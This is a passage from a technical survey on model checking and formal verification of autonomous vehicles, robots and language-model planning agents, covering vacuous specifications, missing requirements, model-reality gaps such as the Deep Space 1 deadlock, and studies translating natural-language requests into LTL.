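The vehicle can satisfy this specification by never calling, because the assumption is then false and the guarantee no longer applies. The engineer probably intended the assumption G (call → F open), which means the gate eventually opens after every call. This assumption still holds if the vehicle never calls, so the vehicle would still have to get through. The guard might never open the gate for a silent vehicle, so the vehicle has to call.

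Chatterjee and colleagues rule out the faulty version by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption no matter what the system does. The guard can't make the vehicle call, so the first assumption fails this test. The second passes because the guard can open the gate after each call.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a test that also covers situations that arise later in the mission. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use it for robots and describe how it works:

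1. Keep the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the system's starting conditions and safety rules.
3. Replace the system's goal with "false", which it can never achieve.
4. Check whether the system can still win from any state that the environment can reach.

If the system can win in this test, it must be making the environment break an assumption. Because the test removes the system's safety rules, it may also flag a way of winning that those rules would have prevented. Maoz and Ringert tried their tools on 79 specifications and found the problem was common. The tools also return a minimal set of assumptions that cause the problem.

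Conner and colleagues show how a sensible repair can introduce this fault. In their models, a robot's actions can fail, and no strategy can guarantee success if the environment makes every attempt fail. They first assumed that, again and again, the robot either isn't attempting the action or is about to complete it. This was too weak, because the robot can satisfy the assumption by doing something else between attempts, such as logging the failure, even if every attempt fails.

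The natural repair is to add a flag that stays on from the first attempt until the action succeeds. The new assumption is that, again and again, either the flag is off or the action succeeds. But the robot can make this assumption false by giving up after a failure, because the flag then stays on and the action can't succeed without another attempt.

A check passed for the wrong reason with a simulated delivery robot. The synthesis tool reported that the specification was realizable, but in the strategy it returned, the robot could enter a loop of three states. In that loop, the robot kept trying to put an item down and never moved again, so it never finished the delivery.

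Conner and colleagues now also check each finished strategy for loops that have no path to the goal. This would catch the delivery robot's strategy, but it passes a strategy with a loop that the robot could leave but never does. They also recommend a specification without the flag. It requires the robot, again and again, to either reach its goal or have an attempt fail. If the failures eventually stop, the robot must reach its goal. If they continue forever, the robot need not reach its goal, even if some attempts succeed in between. In six comparisons across four application areas, this was the only specification that always produced a usable controller.

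Synthesis tools can also avoid the problem by constructing controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert do this in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

A checker can't report a conflict with a requirement that isn't in the specification. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde says that missing requirements and assumptions are the major cause of software failure, and that many are missing because people naturally tend to imagine systems in ideal conditions.

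One remedy is a goal model, a graph that breaks each goal into sub-goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each sub-goal. In Van Lamsweerde's example, the goal is for an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes of a report. One sub-goal is to mobilise the allocated ambulance. This sub-goal splits into two, one for ambulances at the station and one for ambulances on the road.

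A model checker can test whether the sub-goals are enough to achieve their parent goal. Suppose an ambulance may also be waiting at a hospital. If the service allocates that ambulance but never mobilises it, the run satisfies both sub-goals but not the parent goal. This counterexample shows that a sub-goal for hospitals is missing.

Van Lamsweerde also lists consistency rules that a program can check. One is that every operation must serve at least one of the lowest-level goals. If an underwater vehicle has a distress beacon that no goal requires, either the beacon is unnecessary or somebody forgot a goal.

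Obstacle analysis looks for obstacles, which are conditions under which the system does not achieve a goal. Engineers identify as many obstacles as possible for each lowest-level goal, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and add countermeasures for the serious ones. One way to find obstacles is to negate the goal and work back through known facts about the surroundings. For example, the goal may be to photograph a wreck, F photo, and a known fact may be that photographs need clear water, G (photo → clear). Then G (not clear), "the water is never clear", is an obstacle. A countermeasure might be a new goal to make a sonar image when the water is murky.

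Engineers have to estimate how likely an obstacle is separately from how likely its consequences are. In van Lamsweerde's example, one estimate is the chance that an ambulance's GPS fails, and the other is the chance that the ambulance gets lost if it does.

Some methods combine model checking with machine learning to generate a "domain-complete" set of obstacles. If none of these obstacles occurs, the goal follows from the recorded facts about the surroundings. The set can therefore miss an obstacle if those facts are incomplete or wrong. For example, if nobody recorded that photographs need clear water, the set may leave out murky water.

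Obstacle analysis also starts from a goal, so it can reveal missing sub-goals and countermeasures but not a missing top-level goal. If the operators of the cave-diving mission ask only for a photograph, the analysis will not include the diver's return, because drowning afterwards would not prevent the photograph.

### What a translation can lose

Translating a specification for a model checker can change it, even if the original is complete and correct. Havelund and colleagues describe Map, which translates spacecraft planning models for Spin, as only "relatively" faithful. Besides durations, Map leaves out real numbers, priorities and a way for an activity to pass a changed value back to the activity that started it.

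Leaving out durations can cause false alarms, but it doesn't hide a fault that depends only on the order of activities. Losing a returned value can also hide a real fault. If a drill reports that it went deeper than planned, the translated model may continue with the planned depth, and Spin could then miss a real fault or report a false one.

Replacing real numbers with whole numbers can make an impossible plan look possible. Suppose the drilling rover really uses 10.4 units of power for each unit of depth. If the engineer rounds this to 10, Spin returns the plan from the repaired model:

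| Power used per unit of depth | At the start | After drilling to depth 7 | After charging | After uplinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (rounded) | 85 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| 10.4 (actual) | 85 | 12.2 | 37.2 | 7.2 |

The rover must keep at least 10 units, so the plan fails. Rounding the power use up to 11 would prevent this, but it could make Spin reject plans that work. Counting power in tenths of a unit would avoid the rounding but give the model ten times as many power levels.

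The user has to rewrite the C++ functions by hand as macros, which paste text into the model. The rover's macro for power use is `(depth*10)`. This works in the example, where `depth` is a single number. But if someone later called it with `3+4`, the result would be `(3+4*10)`, or 43 instead of 70, and the rover would appear to have 27 more units of power than it has. Writing `((depth)*10)` would prevent this.

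The cave-diving results depend on a translation too. The researchers converted the model from the standard planning language into Spin's language, but left checking the conversion for future work. They state that Spin's results hold only if the conversion is valid. They also ran three of their four checks with a planner that reads the standard language, and its results matched Spin's each time, which makes a serious conversion error less likely. But the researchers had also changed some actions so that the diver could enter the water again, and a mistake in those changes could have produced the same wrong result in both tools.

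Engineers can test a translation by replaying plans from each model in the other. Replaying Spin's plans in the original model can reveal plans that the translation wrongly allows. Replaying the original planner's plans in the translated model can reveal plans that the translation wrongly forbids, such as those the CSP# recipe loses when a task fires without any of its sub-tasks. These tests cover only the plans replayed. To cover every run, engineers need a proof like Braman's for the conversion of goal networks into automata.

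## What if the real environment or the real system differs from the model?

A passed check guarantees that a property holds in the real world only if the model includes every run that can really happen. Let M be the set of runs that the model allows, and W the set of runs that can really happen, described with the model's variables. If every run in W is also in M, and the property holds on every run in M, then it holds on every run in W. An engineer can prove that a translation from one model to another preserves every run, but nobody can prove that a model includes every run of the real sea, battery or thruster.

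The model checker establishes that the property holds throughout M. The engineer has to judge whether M contains everything in W, and this is easy to get wrong. Pecheur describes a property that holds for a system of four components but fails for five or more. When a checker reports an error, engineers can trace it to a mistake in the design or in the model. When it reports no error, some doubt remains, which is why some people describe model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right.

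### Too many runs or too few

The consequences of a mismatch depend on its direction and on the question. The table assumes that the model errs in only one direction.

| Question | The model has runs that never happen | The model lacks runs that do happen |
|---|---|---|
| Is every run safe? | "Yes" is reliable. A reported fault may be a false alarm. | A reported fault is real. "Yes" may be false assurance. |
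| Can some run reach the goal? | "No" is reliable. A witness may be impossible in practice. | A witness is real. "No" may be wrong. |

The two-site vehicle starts with 3 units of battery. Suppose a move uses 1 unit in calm water and 2 against a current. If the engineer leaves the current out of the model, every modeled trip to A and straight back ends at base with 1 unit left. In reality, the vehicle may reach A with 1 unit left and need 2 to get home. If the engineer models a current in a lake that has none, the checker reports this stranding as a fault, although it can't happen.

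Model errors have the opposite effect on reachability. The vehicle needs three calm moves to visit both sites. If the model allows calm water but the real current never stops, the checker returns a plan that will never work. If the model always has a current but the real water is sometimes calm, the checker reports that the vehicle cannot visit both sites, although on some days it could.

A strong plan has to succeed however the environment behaves. If the model gives the environment moves that it doesn't have in reality, a strong plan is harder to find, but any plan that works in the model also works in the real environment. Giving the system extra moves is dangerous because the plan may depend on one that the real vehicle can't make.

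Many models allow some behavior that is impossible in the real system and leave out some that is possible. Braman's reduced rover model let a sensor fail at moments when the real one never would, while the Titan conversion ruled out two changes in the same time step. If a model has both kinds of error, neither a pass nor a fault found in the model is certain to hold for the real system.

### A survey that used too much energy

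The GRAVITAS software handles such mismatches by replanning while the vehicle is under way. A monitor turns sensor readings into estimates of position and speed, an interpreter uses them to update the model, and an evaluator checks whether the current plan still fits. If it doesn't, PAT makes a new one.

Bride and colleagues tried this on a simulated REMUS-100 with 60,000 units of energy and three areas to survey. The rewards were 51,918 for the upper-right area, 31,313 for the lower-right and 22,807 for the lower-left. The simulator had a 20% chance of switching on a strong opposing current, which doubled the vehicle's energy use for an unpredictable time. Such currents are rarer in reality, but the researchers wanted enough uncertainty to make replanning necessary.

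The vehicle met the current during the first survey, which used 23,284 units of energy instead of the expected 14,400. The interpreter raised the assumed rate of energy use by 62%. At that rate, the vehicle no longer had enough energy to survey all three areas, so PAT kept the lower-right area because its reward was greater. Judging by the rewards, the vehicle had already surveyed the upper-right area and now skipped the lower-left one. Near the end of the second survey, the software detected that the vehicle had covered the whole area before its last pass, and PAT sent it straight to the recovery point, which it reached.

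| Survey | Expected at the original rate | Expected at the rate then in use | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14,400 | 14,400 | 23,284 |
| Second | 16,800 | 27,216 | 17,411 |

(The figure of 16,800 is 27,216 divided by 1.62.)

Before the mission, PAT had proved that the model never generates a plan in which the vehicle runs out of battery. That proof depends on the assumed energy use per metre, and the actual use during the first survey differed from it. The proof could not have revealed the difference, but the monitoring detected it by comparing the energy used with the energy expected. The monitoring also supplied a new rate, which PAT used to ensure that the new plan fitted the battery.

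Bride and colleagues write that the new plan was "formally guaranteed to meet the mission requirements", but the guarantee covered only currents that raised energy use by no more than 62%. Their own simulator could produce a current that doubled it. After the first survey, the vehicle had at most 60,000 − 23,284 = 36,716 units left. If the current had lasted throughout the second survey, that survey would have used 2 × 16,800 = 33,600 units, leaving at most 3,116 for all other travel, including the trip to the recovery point, when the current could have returned. The researchers don't say how much energy that trip needed, so the vehicle might still have made it, but PAT had not proved that it would.

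The update may also have been too pessimistic. The current was temporary, but the interpreter treated the higher rate as lasting. The second survey came close to the original estimate, although the vehicle skipped the last pass. Perhaps it could have surveyed all three areas. The researchers report neither the energy needed for the third area nor a comparison run without replanning, so the simulation doesn't show whether replanning saved the vehicle or made it skip an area unnecessarily.

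### Between the plan and the rudder

PAT's plan for the survey is a list of positions, but the vehicle needs a heading, a speed and a depth, and it can turn only so fast. In the simulation, a separate program therefore joined the positions with smooth curves, and a controller followed them. Nobody proved that what PAT had proved about the plan still holds after these steps. Bride and colleagues say such a proof would include showing that a certain rudder angle takes the vehicle in the planned direction, which depends on the hardware. They left the proof for future work.

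The difference between the model and reality affects the proof that the vehicle never hits an obstacle. In the printed model, `goto` moves the vehicle from one location to the next in a single step, and the safety condition only requires that its position never equals an obstacle's position. The proof therefore covers the locations but not the route between them, where the vehicle could still hit a rock. To cover the route, the engineer could make the guard of `goto` reject any route that passes too close to an obstacle, allowing for the width of the curves and for steering errors. Tests of the controller would then have to show that the vehicle stays within that margin.

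### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

A model can also become out of date when the system it describes changes. Remote Agent's executive, the part that carries out plans, runs many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA team checked part of the executive with Spin in April and May 1997. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model of how tasks lock and release the conditions they depend on, such as a camera being switched on. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Spin found five errors. Four were caused by tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency.

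One error was in a background process that sleeps until something changes. Before sleeping, it compares event counters to check for missed changes. If a change arrives after the comparison but before the process is asleep, the process misses it. The team suggested making the comparison and the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt.

The deadlock in flight had the same form, but with two tasks that wake each other:

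1. Task 1 checks its event counter, finds nothing new and decides to wait.
2. Before it starts waiting, task 2 signals an event. Task 1 has already checked the counter, so it doesn't notice.
3. Task 1 starts waiting for the next event from task 2.
4. Task 2 waits for an event from task 1, and neither ever wakes.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the timeline. Remote Agent's control of the spacecraft was confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team saw that Remote Agent had not ended a period of engine thrust as planned. By then it had run for about 20 hours, rather than the "few hours" in Pecheur's summary, and had met about 70% of its objectives. The team stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the computer scientist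 Nicola Muscettola says Remote Agent itself provided a list of possible causes.

The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in the short time remaining. On Friday, the unpatched software flew a new six-hour scenario and met the other 30% of the objectives.

Chien's survey records that Spin had checked the same component before the flight. According to Havelund and colleagues, programmers wrote the faulty code after that 1997 check had ended, so the check could not have found the deadlock. The check was also meant to evaluate the technology, and the team had no resources to model the whole executive. Over 300 hours of system tests did not reveal the deadlock either. A passed check applies only to the version that was checked, and a later change can bring back an error that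 the check had found elsewhere.

After the flight, the NASA group behind the 1997 check tried to find the bug over a weekend without being told where it was. Half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half modelled those lines in Java, and by Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for routine checking because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997.

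The weekend model shows how an informal simplification can change the set of runs. To keep the model small, the group made the event counter start again after every third event. Three events in quick succession then look like none, so a task in the model can miss events that the real task would notice. The group later built a tool that replaces the counter with a yes-or-no fact, whether the task's copy of the count is up to date. A new event makes an up-to-date copy out of date. If the copy was already out of date, and no other recorded fact determines whether it still is, the checker tries both answers. The simplified program then allows every run the original did, plus some others.

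Other assumptions about the spacecraft proved wrong without causing serious harm. Nayak and colleagues report that their planner tests had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour. The file of target asteroids on board differed from the copy used in ground tests, so the planner solved a slightly different problem from the one tested. On Friday, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so Remote Agent had incorrect information about the spacecraft's state.

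### Right choices on wrong beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, assume that no model of the real world can be exact. They therefore propose to verify the system's choices, given what it believes, instead of the effects of those choices. This requires a separate program, called a rational agent, that makes the important decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans, while ordinary control software does the steering.

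Let B p mean "the agent believes p". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces the usual safety property G (not bad) with G (B not bad). The paper explains this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula requires more, because an agent with no belief either way would violate it. The weaker formula G (not B bad) matches the explanation, but an agent with no means of detecting danger would satisfy it vacuously.

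The method has four steps:

1. Work out from the agent's program which inputs it can receive from sensors and other agents.
2. Let the checker try every combination of these inputs whenever the agent asks for them.
3. Check the agent's beliefs and choices on every resulting run.
4. Write any assumptions about the world as separate formulas, and derive what follows from them.

The checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program, so the engineers don't have to write a model of it that could go out of date. AJPF extends a later version of Java PathFinder, a tool that NASA began to develop because modelling Remote Agent by hand had taken so long. Checking a program directly is typically much slower than checking a simplified model.

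In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Whenever the robot reads its sensors, the checker tries both "person here" and "nobody here". Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has been in every square.

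The conclusion that the robot really finds the person requires three additional assumptions: the sensors are correct, the motors are correct, and the person stays still. A person who moves may crawl from an unsearched square into one that the robot has already searched.

The assumption about the motors matters because, in the printed program, the robot records that it is in the next square before it sends the command to move there. If its wheels were stuck, it could "visit" all nine squares without moving and conclude that the area is empty, and every property proved about its beliefs would still hold.

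Trying all inputs also limits what engineers can prove about success. A second robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Since the sensors might never report this, Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the robot ever believes the person is free, but they could prove that it forms the intention to free the person.

The approach can still expose real faults. A satellite agent had to return to its path if a leaking fuel line pushed it off course. While trying to prove that it would always do so under suitable conditions, the researchers found that a request to go elsewhere could, if it arrived at the wrong moment, make the agent try to move to two places at once.

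Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that even "unrestricted" inputs involve some modelling, because someone decides which inputs exist and when they can change. They argue that these decisions are at least easy to state, whereas the assumptions in a detailed model of the world may be hidden in its code.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate question. They value this separation because it distinguishes a system that knowingly chooses danger from one that was misinformed. The difference matters to an investigator, but the vehicle is lost in either case. In the GRAVITAS simulation, the decisions were sensible given the estimated energy use, but the estimate was wrong in both surveys.

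### Testing the assumptions during the mission

Once engineers have written down the assumptions behind a proof, they can have the system test many of them while it operates. Some are much easier to test than others:

| Assumption | How the system could test it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A metre uses at most r units of energy. | Compare the energy used with the distance covered. | A change since the last comparison. |
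| The robot is where it believes it is. | Compare with a second, independent position fix. | An error that affects both. |
| The sensors detect every person. | Search again with another type of sensor. | A person neither sensor can detect. |
| The gate opens again and again. | Watch the gate. | Any violation, because the gate may always open later. |

To make the last assumption testable, the engineer has to add a deadline, such as "the gate opens at least once an hour". A monitor can then report a violation after an hour, but the vehicle must have enough charge left to respond.

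In the GRAVITAS run, replanning took place at the end of each survey, but a vehicle that waits that long may detect a current too late to get home. Comparing its energy use with the model's prediction every few minutes would leave it more options.

After a violation, the system can update the model and check again, but a new value helps only if the model has the right variables. The survey model had a single rate of energy use and no variable for a current that comes and goes, so it could only treat a temporary current as a permanent change. For systems that change their own behaviour, Pecheur suggests verifying the affected parts before a change takes effect.

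Operators could instead insist on a plan that works even if the current never stops, but such a plan has to allow for more energy use. With the current running throughout, the two surveys that the vehicle completed could have taken 2 × 14,400 + 2 × 16,800 = 62,400 units, which is more than its full battery. The operators would therefore have had to give up one of the surveys before the start.

A better compromise is to use the average rate of energy use for choosing areas and the worst rate for deciding when to turn back. Suppose the trip home normally takes 4,000 units of charge. If a current can at most double this, a vehicle that always heads home before its charge falls below 8,000 will get home. Engineers can check this rule before deployment by letting the current start or stop at any step of the model. The vehicle may have to leave a survey unfinished, but it can return without relying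 on a forecast, provided that the current never more than doubles the energy use and the battery gauge is accurate.

### What a pass is worth to a regulator

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations. This is a legal judgement and usually relies on written standards. At the time, most standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, and engineers had no way to turn written standards directly into formal specifications for a checker.

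Fisher, Dennis and Webster showed on a small scale what such specifications might look like. They translated three of the British "Rules of the Air" into formulas and checked the decision-making agent of a simulated unmanned aircraft against them. One rule forbids taxiing without permission. Its formula, G (B taxiing → B clearance_given), requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. The agent passed. But an agent that misheard the controller could break the actual rule and still satisfy the formula, because it would believe it had clearance.

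Translating the rules into formulas can also reveal conflicts between them. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right, but near an aerodrome it must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Read literally, the two rules leave an aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome with no legal move. The formulas avoid the conflict by applying the aerodrome rule only to turns made for navigation. A regulator would have to decide whether that is what the rule means.

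Safety arguments for crewed aircraft usually assume that a well-informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that engineers need not assume this of an autonomous agent, because they can examine its choices in detail. But safety depends on more than choices, and licensing authorities, for example, also test a pilot's eyesight. The researchers therefore use model checking only for decisions, and recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software and real-world tests for the hardware.

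In a safety case for the survey vehicle, "it never runs out of battery" would therefore have to be split into three claims. The first is that the plans never need more energy than the battery holds, provided that travelling a metre uses at most r units of energy. The second is that travelling a metre does use at most r units in the waters where the vehicle will operate. The third is that the vehicle turns back in time if the measured use is higher. Model checking can establish the first claim, but only sea trials can support the second. The third needs both, because the software makes the decision and the battery gauge provides the measurement. A regulator would also need to know which version of the software the engineers had checked, since the fault on Deep Space 1 was in code written after the check.

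## Can the goals and plans of language-model agents be checked this way?

In model checking, an engineer normally writes a formal model and a formula. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained to produce text, usually starts with neither. Someone types a request, and the language model replies with a list of steps, both in ordinary language. A model checker can't process ordinary language, so the request must first be translated into a formula and the steps into a transition system. In recent research, a language model often does this translation too.

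The scope of the check also becomes less clear. Suppose someone asks the two-site vehicle, which has 3 units of battery, to visit both sites, and a language model answers "go to A, return to base, go to B".

| What the checker examines | Runs in the formal model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the written plan | one | It visits both sites. |
| every plan the domain allows | four | Two visit both sites and two don't. |
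| the agent that picks each move | whatever the agent might do | It depends on where the agent goes from base with 1 unit left. |

Most of the experiments with language models belong in the first row. A pass there guarantees nothing about the third row if the agent can change its decision at base.

### One plan, judged in two ways

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested such a check at J.P. Morgan. Their plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that describes the actions, the starting situation, the goal and a proposed plan in ordinary language. The task was to decide whether the plan is valid. They gave a language model one worked example and had it write a model for the checker NuSMV in four steps:

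1. Make a true-or-false variable for each fact.
2. Set the starting values.
3. Write each action as an update that takes effect only if its preconditions hold.
4. Add a variable called `stage` that moves through the plan one action at a time.

The goal became the formula `F goal`. Because `stage` fixes the order of the actions, there is only one run to check. If NuSMV could not parse the language model's output, the case counted as undecided. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly, without a formal model.

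| Language model | Method | Undecided | Right, of decided cases | Right, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 80% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.6% |

(The last column follows from the two before it.)

The formal check did worse than direct judgement with both language models, and with GPT-5 it took about three times as long. Most of GPT-5's errors with the formal check were harmless rejections of valid plans. Based on the published precision and recall, it wrongly rejected about 36 valid plans in every 1,000 and wrongly accepted about 3 invalid ones, while direct judgement wrongly accepted about 2. An operator who mainly wants to avoid accepting invalid plans would therefore have gained nothing from the formal check.

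The errors most likely came from the translation, and they don't count against NuSMV, which can only check the formal model it receives. The test also didn't require exhaustive search, the main strength of model checking, because a reader can check a fixed plan by following it step by step. The result would matter more if direct judgement also beat the checker at deciding whether *any* plan exists, or whether every order of steps is safe, but the experiment did not include those questions.

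A verdict is not more reliable just because a model checker produced it. Ramani and colleagues argue that model checking offers guarantees that a language model's opinion lacks, but those guarantees apply only to the formal model. They acknowledge that some of GPT-5's formal models passed without fully reflecting the plan. They don't say how many, so an unknown share of the correct verdicts may have been luck.

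An invalid plan can satisfy the formula F goal. Suppose the vehicle's plan is to go to A, drive straight from A to B, return to base and go to B. No direct route joins A and B, so the plan is invalid. But if the formal model ignores an action whose precondition fails, the vehicle stays at A, then returns to base and goes to B, so it still visits both sites. To catch this, the formal model needs a marker that becomes true when the plan attempts an impossible action, and the check must require that the marker stays false.

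The formal approach does have a benefit if somebody inspects its output, because it produces a file that a person can read, correct and run again, and a counterexample when the plan fails.

### Writing the mission and the formula separately

When one language model writes both the formal model and the formula, a single misreading of the request can end up in both, and the check will pass. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, try to prevent this in a mission planner for farm robots. It works in five steps:

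1. One agent writes the mission as a structured file, using only actions that the robot can perform. A fixed program, not a language model, converts the file for the model checker Spin.
2. A second agent reads the same request, but not the first agent's mission, and writes an LTL formula.
3. The two agents compare how many tasks they found, and nothing else.
4. A program called Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and an approver decides whether they match the request.
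5. Spin checks the mission against the formula.

If the approver rejects the examples, the second agent rewrites the formula. If Spin finds a violation, the first agent rewrites the mission. The system allows ten retries per mission.

The example runs are the most useful part for someone who can't read LTL. One request was to go to the northernmost tree and take its temperature, then measure carbon dioxide if the reading is below 30 °C and take a thermal picture otherwise. An example run for this request reads: move to the northernmost tree, take the temperature, low temperature, measure carbon dioxide. A farmer could approve that run, but in the experiments GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) did the approving. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), so they might still misread a request in the same way.

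The researchers ran 14 missions five times each. An attempt succeeded if the language models agreed, Spin found no violation and the mission was what the user wanted.

| Type of request | Missions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| precise wording | 5 | 24 of 25 |
| vague wording | 5 | 19 of 25 |
| farmers' own requests | 4 | 20 of 20 |

Eleven missions succeeded every time. The two worst succeeded in two of five attempts, and both had vague wording. One of them had succeeded every time when the researchers worded it precisely. The system recorded 16 conflicts, in which the approver rejected the formula or Spin rejected the mission, and it recovered from 10. One recovery involved an ambiguous request for two readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings at each tree, one at each tree, or two taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and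 the second agent then wrote a better formula.

When the agents disagree, the system cannot determine which of them is wrong. It first treats the formula as wrong, and treats the mission as wrong only after the approver has accepted the formula. Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried letting the agents share more information, but found that this biased them towards each other's answers.

We can't tell from these numbers how many bad missions the checks stopped, because the table has no results for the same requests without the checks. The robots also ran only in simulation.

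The checks missed the most instructive failure. A farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but its plan would have taken the robot out of the field. This appears to be one of the farmers' requests that scored five out of five.

The mission matched the farmer's request, but Spin didn't check whether the request itself fit the field, which was the problem. Whether the robot can plant 300 feet in one row without crossing the boundary is an ordinary reachability check. It needs a formal model that includes the robot's position, and a rule about the boundary that the farmer never mentioned. The planner's formulas can't use the operator G, so they can't include "always stay in the field", but they can include `in_field U finished`. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a planner also needs constraints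 that apply to every mission.

### Does the formula mean what the person meant?

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) asks the user to approve the rules. It uses GPT-4 to extract them from a request, fit each one to an LTL template and translate it back into English. The user ticks the correct rules and sets how strictly each one applies. A model checker then tests GPT-4's plan and lists the rules the plan breaks. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at the plan.

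Twelve people tried the full system and versions with parts removed. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than both a version where they couldn't review the rules and a language model alone. Ease of use did not differ significantly. Without the review step, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't fix them. The study measured what people thought of the plans, not whether the plans were correct, so it is evidence that people want to see the rules, but much weaker evidence that seeing them leads to better plans.

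Reading a rule in English may not be enough to catch a mistake. One of VeriPlan's printed templates is for the rule that a cook must not brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed:

G ((not brown) U mixing)

This formula would be right without the G, which makes the condition hold afresh at every moment, including the moment of browning. The cook may therefore brown the meatballs only *while* mixing the ingredients, and someone who mixes first and browns afterwards breaks the rule. But GPT-4 also writes the English version, and it could easily turn this formula back into the sensible rule that the user had in mind, so the user would approve the wrong formula.

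Translating a formula back into English is safer with a fixed procedure. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses grammatical rules that follow the formula symbol by symbol. The English is clumsy, but a mistake in the formula stays visible. Spot's example runs also keep mistakes visible. For the meatball formula, every example that included browning would show mixing at the same moment, which should lead a cook to suspect a mistake.

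Bayat and colleagues also measured how often newer language models get the formula right. They generated 1,475 random formulas, described each in four different ways and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 68–69% of the time and GPT-5.5 63–67%, depending on whether the prompt contained examples. On instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 48% of the time.

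Those results may understate accuracy on typical missions. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some of the random ones had up to 80 symbols, with temporal operators nested nine deep. Few mission operators would ask for anything that complex. The English wording also caused some of the errors. Other language models had written most of the descriptions, and the researchers had to rewrite 29% of these paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

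Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) are more favourable in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six language models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They consider the models good enough to be useful in practice as assistants in a partly automated process. The requirements are closer than random formulas to what an engineer would write, but there were only 15 of them.

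Almost every study finds that the output is more often well formed than correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which presents a system built for this task, reports that 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern for the standard planning language in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem descriptions were well formed but 24.8% were correct, and the best specially trained language model reached 34.2%. They rate the certainty of these figures as very low, because they come from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o is now an old model. For LTL, they cite results between 44% and 86%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

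A formula with the wrong meaning is harder to notice than a syntax error, because the checker still runs and can report an ordinary pass, sometimes a vacuous one. Synthesis worked well for Bayat and colleagues when the formula was right. Their software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot instructions that it supported, and every controller met its specification.

### From one plan to every plan

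The checker can find an unreachable goal or a dangerous order only if it has a formal model of everything the agent could do. So the language model has to describe every action correctly, including those its plan never uses.

Few researchers have tried this. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 articles published up to April 2026. Seven of them generate formal models for model checking, and three generate the formula as well. Most of the evaluations were small and used hand-picked examples, and several tested only whether the output was well formed. The newest language model in any of the articles was GPT-5, so some weak results may no longer hold, and Newcomb and Ochoa call for new tests with current models.

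In one of the seven, by Saccon and colleagues, GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini turns a description of a robot's situation into a Markov decision process, and the model checker Storm, rather than the language model, calculates the best policy. This seems sensible because Storm considers every policy that the formal model allows, so the language model only has to translate the description correctly.

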